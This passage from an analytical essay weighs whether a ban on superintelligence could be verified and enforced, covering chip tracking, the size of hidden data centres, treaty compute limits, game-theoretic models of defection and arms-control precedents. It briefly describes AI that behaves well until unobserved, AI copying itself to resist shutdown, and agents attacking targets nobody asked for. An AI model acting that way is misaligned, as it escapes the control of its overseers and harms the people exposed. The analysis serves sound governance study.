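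The latest impossibility results are compatible with it. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, study agents that combine a fixed language model with a general computing device. They show that no algorithm can always predict whether such an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can decide the question, but in general the computation is too demanding to be practical. They conclude that guardrails, lists of allowed or forbidden actions, and certificates can only be imperfect, and they discuss weaker notions of safety that people could use in practice.

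Another of their results is more troubling for adaptive management. Agents that engineers have proved safe individually can behave unsafely as a group. A regulator who certifies each part of a system may therefore be wrong to conclude that the whole is safe. Amodei's main example of danger is a swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, so the worry is more than theoretical.

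*The Alignment Trap* presents a starker choice, in which society either limits AI to systems simple enough to verify or builds powerful ones and accepts a risk it cannot eliminate. It argues that traditional safety engineering depends on listing every way a system can fail, which nobody can do for AI, so a "safety-critical AI system" is a contradiction in terms. But many engineers work on machines whose failures they cannot list completely, and they rely on margins, inspections and shutdown procedures. The difficulty is deciding how much risk to accept, which impossibility theorems don't help with.

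Actual proposals can be permissive. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project gives the example of a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month. A company that ran at the cap for a year would have about an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe. The people who suggest this think the present course is far worse, and they expect safety research to reduce the risk. If the risk didn't fall, a risk budget would have the same problem with permanence as a ban.

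*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a formal argument for adjusting the rules as evidence arrives. In its model, a regulator doesn't know whether a technology is good or harmful and can learn about it by scaling it up or by waiting. Scaling up is irreversible, while waiting delays the benefits. The firm may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. The paper proves that the best worst-case guarantee comes from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm can scale the technology in each period and changes with new evidence. It is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. The underlying reason is that a society that holds back now can still stop the technology later.

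A speed limit of this kind can be set at zero, which amounts to a ban, and a sufficiently pessimistic regulator would set it there. The proof also assumes that the firm never exceeds the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore show what a government should do if firms obey its rules, but not whether firms will obey them. The futility argument starts from that question.

Adaptive management also assumes, without saying so, that warnings come before the irreversible mistake and that people survive long enough to act on them. Regulators can adjust a fishing quota every year because one bad season doesn't wipe out the fish. The break-ins of 2026 are encouraging because they were frightening, did limited damage and led companies to change their plans. If later systems fail as visibly, regulators can learn from them. But a superintelligence that behaved well until it no longer had to would give no such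 warning, and by the time it misbehaved, nobody would be able to change the rules.

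## Whether a ban could be detected and enforced

Koonin claims that advanced AI leaves outsiders nothing to inspect. Whether this is true depends partly on the size of what inspectors are looking for. A ban would have to cover both data centres that use as much electricity as a city and model files that fit on a portable drive, and inspectors would have a much better chance of finding the data centres.

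### Why proposals target chips

Most plans for enforcing a ban start with chips, because anyone can copy software but very few companies can make the hardware. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A new producer could hardly start up unnoticed, because the equipment is so expensive. *Building the Pause Button*, a proposal from PauseAI, which campaigns for a global pause, says one lithography machine costs $200 million and a modern chip factory $10 billion to $20 billion.

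China is the main exception. PauseAI reports that by 2024 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could make AI chips without ASML's best machines, though the chips were about three years behind those of the leading manufacturers and many were defective.

Large sites also need power and cooling. A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). An inspectorate could visit every data centre with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, since a 2023 estimate cited in the same paper puts their number at only about 500 worldwide.

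### Three problems for inspectors

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a computing facility can get before each method of enforcement stops working, a size they call the enforcement breaking point. (A GPU is the type of chip most AI developers use.) They start from the principle that wherever somebody has enough chips to break an agreement, those chips must be under control, and divide the task into three problems.

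| Problem | Main measures | Last resort | If smaller sites become dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Escape:** a monitored site does forbidden work | Inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, repeating declared jobs to check them | Cut the power | Costs rise, but the measures still work |
| **Uncontrolled acquisition:** new chips reach someone outside the system | Tracking each chip from the factory to a monitored site | Halt chip production | The measures work as long as few factories can make the chips |
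| **Hidden capacity:** existing chips sit in a site that inspectors don't know about | Satellites, electricity and sales records, informants | None | Detection fails first, at roughly 10 MW or 10,000 H100-equivalents |

Hidden computing capacity is the weak point because a government can't switch off a data centre it hasn't found. The other failures have a last resort. A government that doubts its cameras in a known data centre can switch it off, and governments that lose track of new chips can close the handful of factories that make them.

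Koopmanschap and Barten then sort the measures in eight proposals under these headings. The eight are a treaty drafted by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a paper on a "pause button" for compute, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and four studies of verification, including *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Of the 34 kinds of measure, 15 deal with escape and only 8 with hidden capacity. *Keep the Future Human* and the pause-button paper include none for hidden capacity. The literature has therefore concentrated on monitoring chips that governments already know about.

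### How the 10,000 figure arises

Koopmanschap and Barten take their chip counts from the research group Epoch AI, which puts the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only about 3 million, or 15% of the total. The share is low partly because Epoch used public sources and looked only for very large sites, and intelligence agencies could surely locate more.

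Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, Epoch attributes 1.1 million to China as a whole. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. That limit is not very reassuring, because a million chips would fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

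How small a data centre must be to escape notice from above depends mainly on its cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and needs large water chillers or an array of cooling towers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a small building with an array of them looks unusual. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

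The programmer Joshua Clymer tested software that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis. The analysis shows that outsiders can find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, but it doesn't prove that they can't find smaller ones.

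Electricity records are of limited help in identifying data centres, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load day and night. Informants might help more, because their reports don't depend on what a building looks like. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could work even if developers split their work among fairly small clusters. However, small sites employ fewer people who might become informants.

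All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. In *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), a summary for an online forum, they say a pause seems enforceable as long as the largest dangerous computation needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Against a determined government, the safer threshold is probably several times higher.

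They also assess only technical feasibility. Property law, trade secrets or a state's refusal to admit inspectors could prevent enforcement even where it is technically feasible. They exclude consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, and don't consider what governments would do after finding a forbidden site.

### How falling requirements erode enforcement

Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of given ability with less compute. If a training run needs N₀ chips today and the need falls by a factor of g each year, the time until N chips are enough is

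t = ln(N₀/N) / ln g.

Suppose, for illustration, that matching today's best models takes 200,000 H100-equivalents.

| Yearly fall in the number needed | Years until 10,000 are enough | Years until 1,000 are enough | Years until 100 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.7 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Sixtyfold | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

The threefold and sixtyfold rates are the low and high ends of the range of published estimates given in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Barnett, who works at MIRI, also says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs. If that number falls threefold each year, the breaking point is 2.1 years away starting from 100,000 GPUs and has already arrived starting from 10,000.

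The estimates differ so much partly because researchers infer progress from a small number of models that differ in many ways. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that someone who finds a fivefold saving between two models released a month apart, and carelessly assumes the same saving every month, could calculate a yearly improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million, times.

The threefold estimate may also include some gains that come from larger training runs rather than better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many improvements save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Developers' compute budgets have grown about fourfold a year. If that growth accounts for part of the estimate, a limit on the size of training runs would itself slow the erosion, and a small secret project would gain less from the latest methods than the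 table implies.

Other trends make enforcement harder. Satellites can detect a site's heat and buildings but not how much computation it does, so if new chips do three times as much work per watt, a 10 MW site will hold 30,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. Barnett also expects that better methods of training one model across many sites would let a developer train without a large site. A developer willing to train for longer also needs fewer chips, since a run that takes three months on 40,000 chips takes a year on 10,000.

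The table covers matching today's models, and nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need. If it needed 100 times as much as today's best models, a threefold yearly fall would reduce the requirement to 10,000 H100-equivalents in about seven years instead of under three. A superintelligence might also need less compute than companies already use, if all they lack is a better method. People learn from far less data than AI models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

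### The treaty and the pause button

The MIRI draft is the most detailed answer to these problems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets it out article by article. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for those above 10^22. The developers of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train it, so they could not legally train it again. People could keep using existing AI.

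Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, governments would have 120 days to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites, where inspectors would check that nobody was training forbidden models. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold partly because 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, even when running efficiently.

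The same arithmetic shows how long larger undeclared sites would need. Other proposals, including the American bill, set much higher limits. The bill's pause starts at 10^25.

| Size of undeclared site, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 (MIRI treaty) | Time to reach 10^25 (pause-button paper) | Time to reach 10^27 (Aguirre; Miotti and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
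| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

Satellites are well suited to monitoring a limit of 10^27 operations, because a site small enough to go undetected would need more than three years to exceed it. But if a superintelligence needed fewer than 10^27 operations, somebody could build one without breaking the rule. The MIRI limit leaves a much larger margin for error but is much harder to enforce, because a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, which satellites would probably miss, could exceed it in 12 days.

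Scher and colleagues think that sites with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. For small sites, they rely on sales records, mandatory declarations, police work and whistleblowers. A few violations wouldn't ruin the treaty, since a secret project that slightly exceeded the training limit of 10^24 FLOP would produce something like DeepSeek-V3, which has already been released without causing a catastrophe. The danger is a secret project that far exceeds the limit or uses much better methods.

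*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building more of the enforcement into the hardware. Its pause button combines limits inside the chips, a register that follows chips from the factory to the user, and laws on exports and production. For instance, a chip might stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a licence, or be blocked from joining a cluster above a certain size. PauseAI wants governments to start by mapping where AI chips are and having their owners install software that enforces such licences.

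Hardware controls could let officials halt forbidden training without being present in every data centre. But many of these controls aren't ready, and Scher and colleagues expect that chip-level monitoring able to resist a capable state will take two to five more years to develop. Even then, officials couldn't update chips at sites they hadn't found. Installing the controls in new chips soon would still help, because AI chips typically last only a few years and the stock of uncontrolled chips would shrink as they wore out.

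### Policing research

Limits on chips do not stop researchers from finding methods that need fewer of them. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to prohibit research that would make general-purpose AI more capable, allow training across scattered sites or improve AI chips. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. They admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that a threefold yearly fall in the compute required would eventually make home computers dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer architecture alone cut the compute required by a factor of seven, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

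In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check that nobody was doing such research. He cites a finding that developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop about half the innovations in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. He calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable". The treaty would let anyone keep a cluster twice as large without monitoring.

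Inspectors would therefore have to watch people as well as machines. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including interviews, search warrants, auditors inside companies, monitoring software on work computers, review of papers before publication, lie detectors and sting operations. These measures are the best evidence for people who object to a ban because of the power it gives the state. Scher himself warns that governments could misuse them for political repression and to suppress legitimate research. American courts might also object. The United States treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional.

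The best defence of the research ban is that it doesn't have to stop every idea. Many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and large experiments need chips that inspectors can find. The leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, most of whom would presumably move to legal work rather than risk prison. Scher guesses that the ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, reducing the number of chips needed to train a given AI from 200,000 to 10,000 would take at least 27 years instead of 2.7.

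That would greatly improve the prospects of a ban, but Scher calls the estimate speculative, and it depends on people doing the research, which AI companies are trying to automate. Once AI systems can do the work, a secret project will need chips but hardly any scientists, so interviews and whistleblowers will be much less useful. A research ban might gain decades if governments imposed it before that point, but very little time if they imposed it afterwards.

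### Copies that nobody can recall

Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. Barnett says that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs can run on only a few. The weights, or parameters, of the largest openly released models take up about a terabyte, and anyone who has a model's weights has the model. An order like the one that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June could not recall weights that thousands of people had downloaded.

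Deletion is hard to verify even if the developer never releases the model. Ordinary training produces many copies across many chips, along with saved earlier versions. A company could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a foreign government. Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem. So once somebody has trained a dangerous model, inspectors have to monitor how people use chips as well as what they train, down to clusters of a few GPUs.

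Barnett also considers AI that could copy itself to new computers and resist attempts to shut it down. A RAND report he cites explored ways to stop such a system, including shutting down the global internet and setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere. He doubts that even these would be enough.

The MIRI treaty accepts that existing open models cannot be recalled. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and many had released the weights. The treaty would let people use these models but forbid further training of them above 10^23 operations. Small sites could also break this limit, since 16 H100-equivalents would reach it in about ten weeks.

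A ban on training therefore has to come before the first dangerous model. Waiting for clear evidence of danger may be too late, because the evidence might be a model that nobody can withdraw. Barnett argues that governments should at least preserve the option of a ban by tracking chips now, since they will get no reliable warning before that option disappears. Tracking would cost far less than a ban, and people who oppose a ban today could support tracking.

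### What exactly the law forbids

A ban on superintelligence needs a legal test that officials can apply before a superintelligence exists. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI capable enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so their proposed treaty also presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. In practice, the treaty forbids training above a certain number of operations, and the definition gives the reason for that limit.

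Its drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. Al Ramiah and colleagues also prefer a compute threshold, because tests for dangerous abilities can miss dangers nobody has thought of.

But compute is only a proxy for danger. A large model for reading medical scans may be harmless, so the MIRI treaty allows exemptions for medicine and self-driving cars. A smaller model may become dangerous without further training if its owner runs it for longer on each problem. Researchers might also invent a form of AI that needs far less compute than today's. The four proposals in the comparison that limit training compute set thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold range.

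Any fixed limit also goes out of date. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold a year, a limit of 10^25 would have to drop to about 4 × 10^22 after five years to rule out the same abilities. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts should lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given standard of performance with less compute than before. The MIRI treaty would let the head of its technical body change the limit immediately for 30 days if delay posed a security risk. These powers would keep the rule up to date, but work that was legal when a company planned it could become a crime before the company finished it.

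### How small a project has to be to escape notice

Koonin's example of someone who trains a model from a bedroom with a credit card is less worrying than it sounds, because the chips are rented from a cloud provider and sit in its data centre. The provider can find out who is renting and how much computing power they use, and a government can require it to ask.

Governments could detect a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents or more, although a very determined state might still hide one. They could also detect a site with about 10,000 if nobody had tried to hide it. Outsiders looking at buildings and electricity use would probably miss a site with 1,000 or fewer, so governments would depend on chip records and informants. The claim that there is nothing to detect is largely right for a research idea tested on eight chips and for a private copy of a model.

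Inspectors can probably still detect frontier training, though Barnett's lower figure would put it at the limit of what they can detect. A government would therefore have a better chance of enforcing a ban on training now than in five years, unless it could also slow the research that makes training cheaper.

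## Whether rival states would keep a ban they could not fully verify

Inspectors could find the largest AI data centres but would probably miss many of the small ones, so a government that joined a ban would have to accept some chance that a rival was cheating. Koonin expects states to defect once restraint requires large sacrifices. A stronger claim is that no rational government would join at all.

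### The argument that a pause is impossible

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its author takes the risk of extinction seriously but thinks that pausing is irrational however dangerous a government believes superintelligence to be.

1. Rivals cooperate only if the game between them continues. Each keeps its word today because cheating would cost it more later than it gains now. The author credits this logic with preventing nuclear war.
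2. The first state to reach superintelligence ends the game. Past some level of capability its lead would feed on itself, the others would have to give in, and nobody could punish it afterwards.
3. Other states could not see this coming. Everyone knows within minutes when a state uses a nuclear weapon, but a state could cross the threshold to superintelligence in secret.
4. A government therefore cannot work out how likely its rival is to cheat, and should choose the action it would regret least in the worst case. That action is to build.

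The third step relies on a companion essay, *Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*. It argues that a secret project could look exactly like permitted research until it crossed the threshold, so monitoring data would never settle whether a rival was complying. Secret nuclear programmes leak evidence that accumulates over years, but the author thinks AI projects leak almost none.

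In the fourth step, regret means the difference between what a government gets and what it would have got from the best choice in hindsight. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* compares two worst cases. If a government pauses, a rival may secretly build a superintelligence and permanently subordinate that government. If the government builds one itself, it may get caught and suffer sanctions or military strikes, which are painful but limited. Each government also knows that the others face the same choice, so suspicion grows until they all start building.

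The first step is overstated. The author says that cooperation requires some chance that the game will last forever, but players can cooperate in a game with a 1% chance of ending each round, even though it is certain to end eventually. In a footnote, the author concedes that random endings are compatible with cooperation, but objects that here a player chooses the ending. This objection is better, because a state that wins outright has nothing to fear from its rivals, though the AI it has built may still be a danger to it.

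### A builder who loses control

A reader commenting on the essay objected that no country wins if AI systems end up in charge. A country that broke the agreement would then be worse off than if it had kept it, the reader argued, and so would have no temptation to cheat. The reader added that a pause gives time for the risk to fall, and that a simple if painful way to verify one is for nobody to build very advanced chip factories or giant data centres.

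The author replied that the model does assume a positive prize for winning, and that the prize becomes a lottery if the winner might be destroyed, but thought this made a pause even harder to defend. A rival could claim to be using its computers for safety research while it built a superintelligence. Limits on data centres would be easier to check than limits on software, but the danger depends on capability, and a better method might reach the dangerous level with less compute. People would also disagree about whether the pause was making AI safer, and the states that cheated would tend to be the most reckless.

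These worries about verification are reasonable, but they don't justify the fourth step. If a builder can lose control, it risks destroying its own country and everyone else's, not just incurring sanctions, when the rival would have kept the agreement. The author argues that governments must plan for secret cheating because they cannot rule it out. They cannot rule out losing control either, so by the same standard they must plan for that too.

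As an alternative, the author tentatively suggests that America and China develop AI together, so that no single country reaches the threshold first. But the author's own third step is also an objection to this proposal, because either country could run a secret project alongside the joint one.

### A game between two states

A small game with invented numbers shows how much a state's choice depends on the chance of keeping control of a superintelligence. Two states each decide once whether to build one. The table gives the payoff to the state making the decision.

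| | The rival refrains | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **The state refrains** | 3 | 0 if control holds, −10 if it fails |
| **The state builds** | 5 if control holds, −10 if it fails | 1 if control holds, −10 if it fails |

Suppose for now that governments see the same chance p of control holding whether one state builds or both do. Building alone is then worth 5p − 10(1 − p), or 15p − 10, which beats the 3 from mutual restraint only if p is above 13/15, about 87%.

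Above 87%, each state does better by building, no matter what the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both build even though both would prefer that neither did. Below 87%, neither state gains by breaking a ban that the other is keeping. But racing is also stable, because a state gains p by joining a rival that is going to build anyway. Joining is worth 11p − 10, and standing aside is worth 10p − 10.

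In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) call this kind of situation a trust dilemma and argue that it describes the race to superintelligence better than a prisoner's dilemma does. Each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so verification helps by informing that expectation. If q is the chance that the rival refrains, refraining is the better choice when q exceeds p/(13 − 14p).

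| Believed chance of keeping control | Value of building alone | Value if both build | Value of refraining while the rival builds | Refraining is better if the rival's chance of refraining exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.25 | 0.45 | −0.5 | Never better |
| 85% | 2.75 | −0.65 | −1.5 | 77% |
| 80% | 2 | −1.2 | −2 | 44% |
| 50% | −2.5 | −4.5 | −5 | 8% |
| 10% | −8.5 | −8.9 | −9 | 1% |

In this game, a government must be confident that its rival's chance of cheating is very close to zero only if it is already close to building for its own reasons. The LessWrong author says that a state that pauses must have this confidence, but a government that puts its chance of control at 50% should refrain even if it thinks its rival will probably cheat. Inspections can therefore leave more doubt about cheating when governments are less confident that they could control AI.

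The rule of least regret also gives a different answer here. The greatest regret from refraining is 2, when the rival refrains and the state could have built safely. The greatest regret from building is 13, when the rival refrains and control fails. The rule therefore favours restraint, but it ignores the odds, so it is a poor guide for anyone who has some idea of them.

The case for restraint is stronger if a second project adds to the danger. Suppose each builder has an independent chance p of keeping control, so both keep it with probability p². Joining a race is then worthwhile only if p is above 10/11, about 91%. Below 87%, a state would do better not to build, whatever its rival did, and the ban would need no verification. Two similar systems might well fail for the same reason, so their risks would not be fully independent. But if hurried builders are more careless, a race would be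 more dangerous than a single project.

### What governments believe

In this game, p is a belief, and governments will act on it whether or not it is true. So persuading them that nobody can control a superintelligence makes a ban easier to keep, even if inspection does not improve.

The 87% figure comes entirely from the invented payoffs. If building alone and keeping control were worth 50 instead of 5, a state would break a ban at any p above 22%. If losing control were worth -100 instead of -10, it would break the ban only at a p above 98%. Leaders who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about building if one of them expects to gain much more from it. In a comment on Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025), Adam Kaufman observes that some people would happily accept a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of a superintelligence that served human aims, while others would refuse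 a 10% risk of extinction for a 90% chance of utopia.

Persuasion also has to work on both governments. If one puts p, the chance of keeping control, at 60% and the other puts it at 95%, the second will build. The second may be the one that is mistaken, since overestimating control would lead a state to build. This is the best version of the worry about recklessness in the LessWrong post, and it counts against assuming that a ban will hold because most governments are frightened.

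Success in safety research could also make a pause harder to maintain. If researchers used the pause to raise the believed chance of control from 50% to 90%, each state would then prefer to build, even though the chance of catastrophe would still be one in ten. The reader who replied to the essay foresaw this and called coordination towards the end of a pause an important problem in its own right.

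### More detailed models

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar game between a leading state and a lagging one. In its model, racing makes a state more likely to win but carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. The harm from losing control, C, is measured against the value of winning safely, which is set at 1. For two equally capable states, the paper's formulas give the following thresholds.

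| Assumptions | Both race if C is below | Restraint and racing are both stable if C is | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything, and states are fairly sure what it takes to win | 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | 8.9 |
| The winner's advantage is 30% smaller | 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | 5.9 |
| The winner takes everything, but states are less sure what it takes to win | 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | 2.2 |

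The last row counts against the LessWrong author's claim that uncertainty never favours caution, because a state that is unsure whether a sprint would win the race has less reason to sprint. The claim may still be right about uncertainty over whether a rival is honest, which Roussel and colleagues do not model.

They also find that a large lead makes the leader willing to pause, but the state behind is still tempted to overtake it. Under the assumptions in the first row, a state far behind would race while the leader paused unless C were above about 4.2.

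Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite expert statements, polls, the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park and the founding of AI safety institutes. This evidence is weaker than the model. One of their examples is President Biden's order on AI safety, which his successor revoked. Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban, and the preprint has not been peer-reviewed.

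Both games have each state decide once, but a real pause would last for years. In Gan's model, a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, which gives the leader time to discover the cheating and restart. If the rival has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, so an agreement is harder to keep between countries with equal compute. Joint safety research helps in this model because both countries gain more from cooperating. If each can verify that the other is doing its share, the agreement remains worthwhile until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

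### The ban on biological weapons

Governments have already tried a ban they could not verify. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it includes no means of checking compliance.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then enlarged its weapons programme. In *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan, many of them run by Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation where he was a deputy head. Milton Leitenberg's testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), puts the total at 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a large testing site. The programme involved the ministries of defence, agriculture and health.

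Western governments were suspicious, especially after an anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 64 people in 1979, but Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Those governments got detailed evidence only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Alibek followed in 1992, and President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

A closed state hid dozens of facilities for 17 years inside industries that had legitimate reasons to grow bacteria, which supports the LessWrong author's third step. The case also shows how much a ban without inspections may depend on informants.

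The United States, by contrast, gave up biological weapons on its own in 1969, before there was a treaty, and did not start again when it came to suspect the Soviet Union of cheating. President Nixon's stated reason was that such weapons had unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences. The United States also had nuclear weapons, so it had little need for biological ones. In terms of the game, it preferred to refrain whatever its rival did.

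The belief that biological weapons were uncontrollable helped lead the United States to give them up without any verification, while the Soviet Union, which knew the same biology, built more. Mistrust may explain the Soviet decision, though Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that an American disinformation effort had not influenced it. A government may also think it can handle a danger that others fear.

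In 2001, negotiators tried to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention with a protocol that included inspections. *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims) reports that more than 50 of the roughly 55 states involved supported using the chairman's text as the basis for an agreement. The United States rejected the text. Its negotiator, Mahley, said the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). Edward Lacey, a State Department official, had told Congress that the protocol would not help certify that a country was complying or show that it wasn't (International Information Programs, *U.S. Official Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention Protocol*, 2001).

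James Leonard, a former American ambassador to the disarmament talks, told the same hearing that the protocol was clearly imperfect but would still make America safer. The talks might have failed anyway, since some states were holding out for changes that would have weakened the convention.

The American objection was that the inspections would be futile. International Information Programs (2001) quotes an official who said the protocol "added nothing to our verification capabilities" but stressed that the United States still supported the convention. A government can therefore believe that nobody can verify a ban and still want to keep it. The objection about business secrets would probably come up again with AI, because inspectors who can tell what a data centre is doing may also learn things its owner wants to hide.

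### The test-ban talks

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took a different course with nuclear tests, and banned only the ones they could detect.

In 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and designed a monitoring network of 160 to 170 land posts and about ten ships. They thought it would probably identify explosions of 5 kilotons or more. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then began negotiating a test ban and stopped testing while they talked. But new data from American underground tests soon suggested that small explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had believed. American physicists also calculated that setting off a bomb in a very large cavity might make its seismic signal hundreds of times weaker.

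Inspectors could have visited the sites of suspicious tremors, but the two sides could not agree on how often. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept three. American politicians feared cheating, while Soviet leaders feared that the inspectors would be spies.

The treaty the three powers signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each state could detect those tests with its own instruments, so the treaty needed no inspectors. It left underground tests legal, and the nuclear powers moved their testing underground. Most of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place underground after the treaty was signed. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had alarmed the public, but did little to stop the development of new weapons.

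An AI treaty drafted in the same way would forbid only the huge training runs that outsiders can detect. States might find it fairly easy to keep, but developers would have a strong reason to look for methods that need fewer chips, much as weapons designers learned to test underground.

The informal halt in testing during the talks is also a warning. It lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 with a large series of atmospheric explosions that it must have spent months preparing. The Americans resumed two weeks later and lost little by the delay. Someone who thinks the first superintelligence will be decisive would say that a country surprised this way by an AI project might have no chance to respond.

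### Why AI is harder to give up

Biological weapons were slow and hard to aim, and they could infect the army that used them. A state with nuclear weapons could give up biological ones without losing much military strength. Nuclear tests were more useful, but the 1963 treaty allowed states to go on testing underground. AI already helps armed forces to analyse intelligence and attack computer networks, so they would lose a great deal from a general halt. Either superpower would find a rival's secret lead in AI far harder to tolerate than America found Soviet anthrax.

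The earlier treaties also required states to give up little civilian work. The 1972 convention left vaccine research legal because it prohibits biological agents only when they have no peaceful justification, and atmospheric nuclear explosions had few valuable peaceful uses. Giving up AI development would bring the wider losses that Koonin describes.

Both differences are smaller for a ban that covers only superintelligence, since an uncontrollable system would bring no medical benefits and would have no more military value than a germ that killed both armies. Whether a government agrees depends on its estimate of p, so current American and Chinese views of the danger matter more than the precedents.

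### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have started to talk about AI risks, though neither has offered to limit development. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, and the Chinese State Council called it the AI dialogue. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the talks are about systems far more capable than people.

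On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

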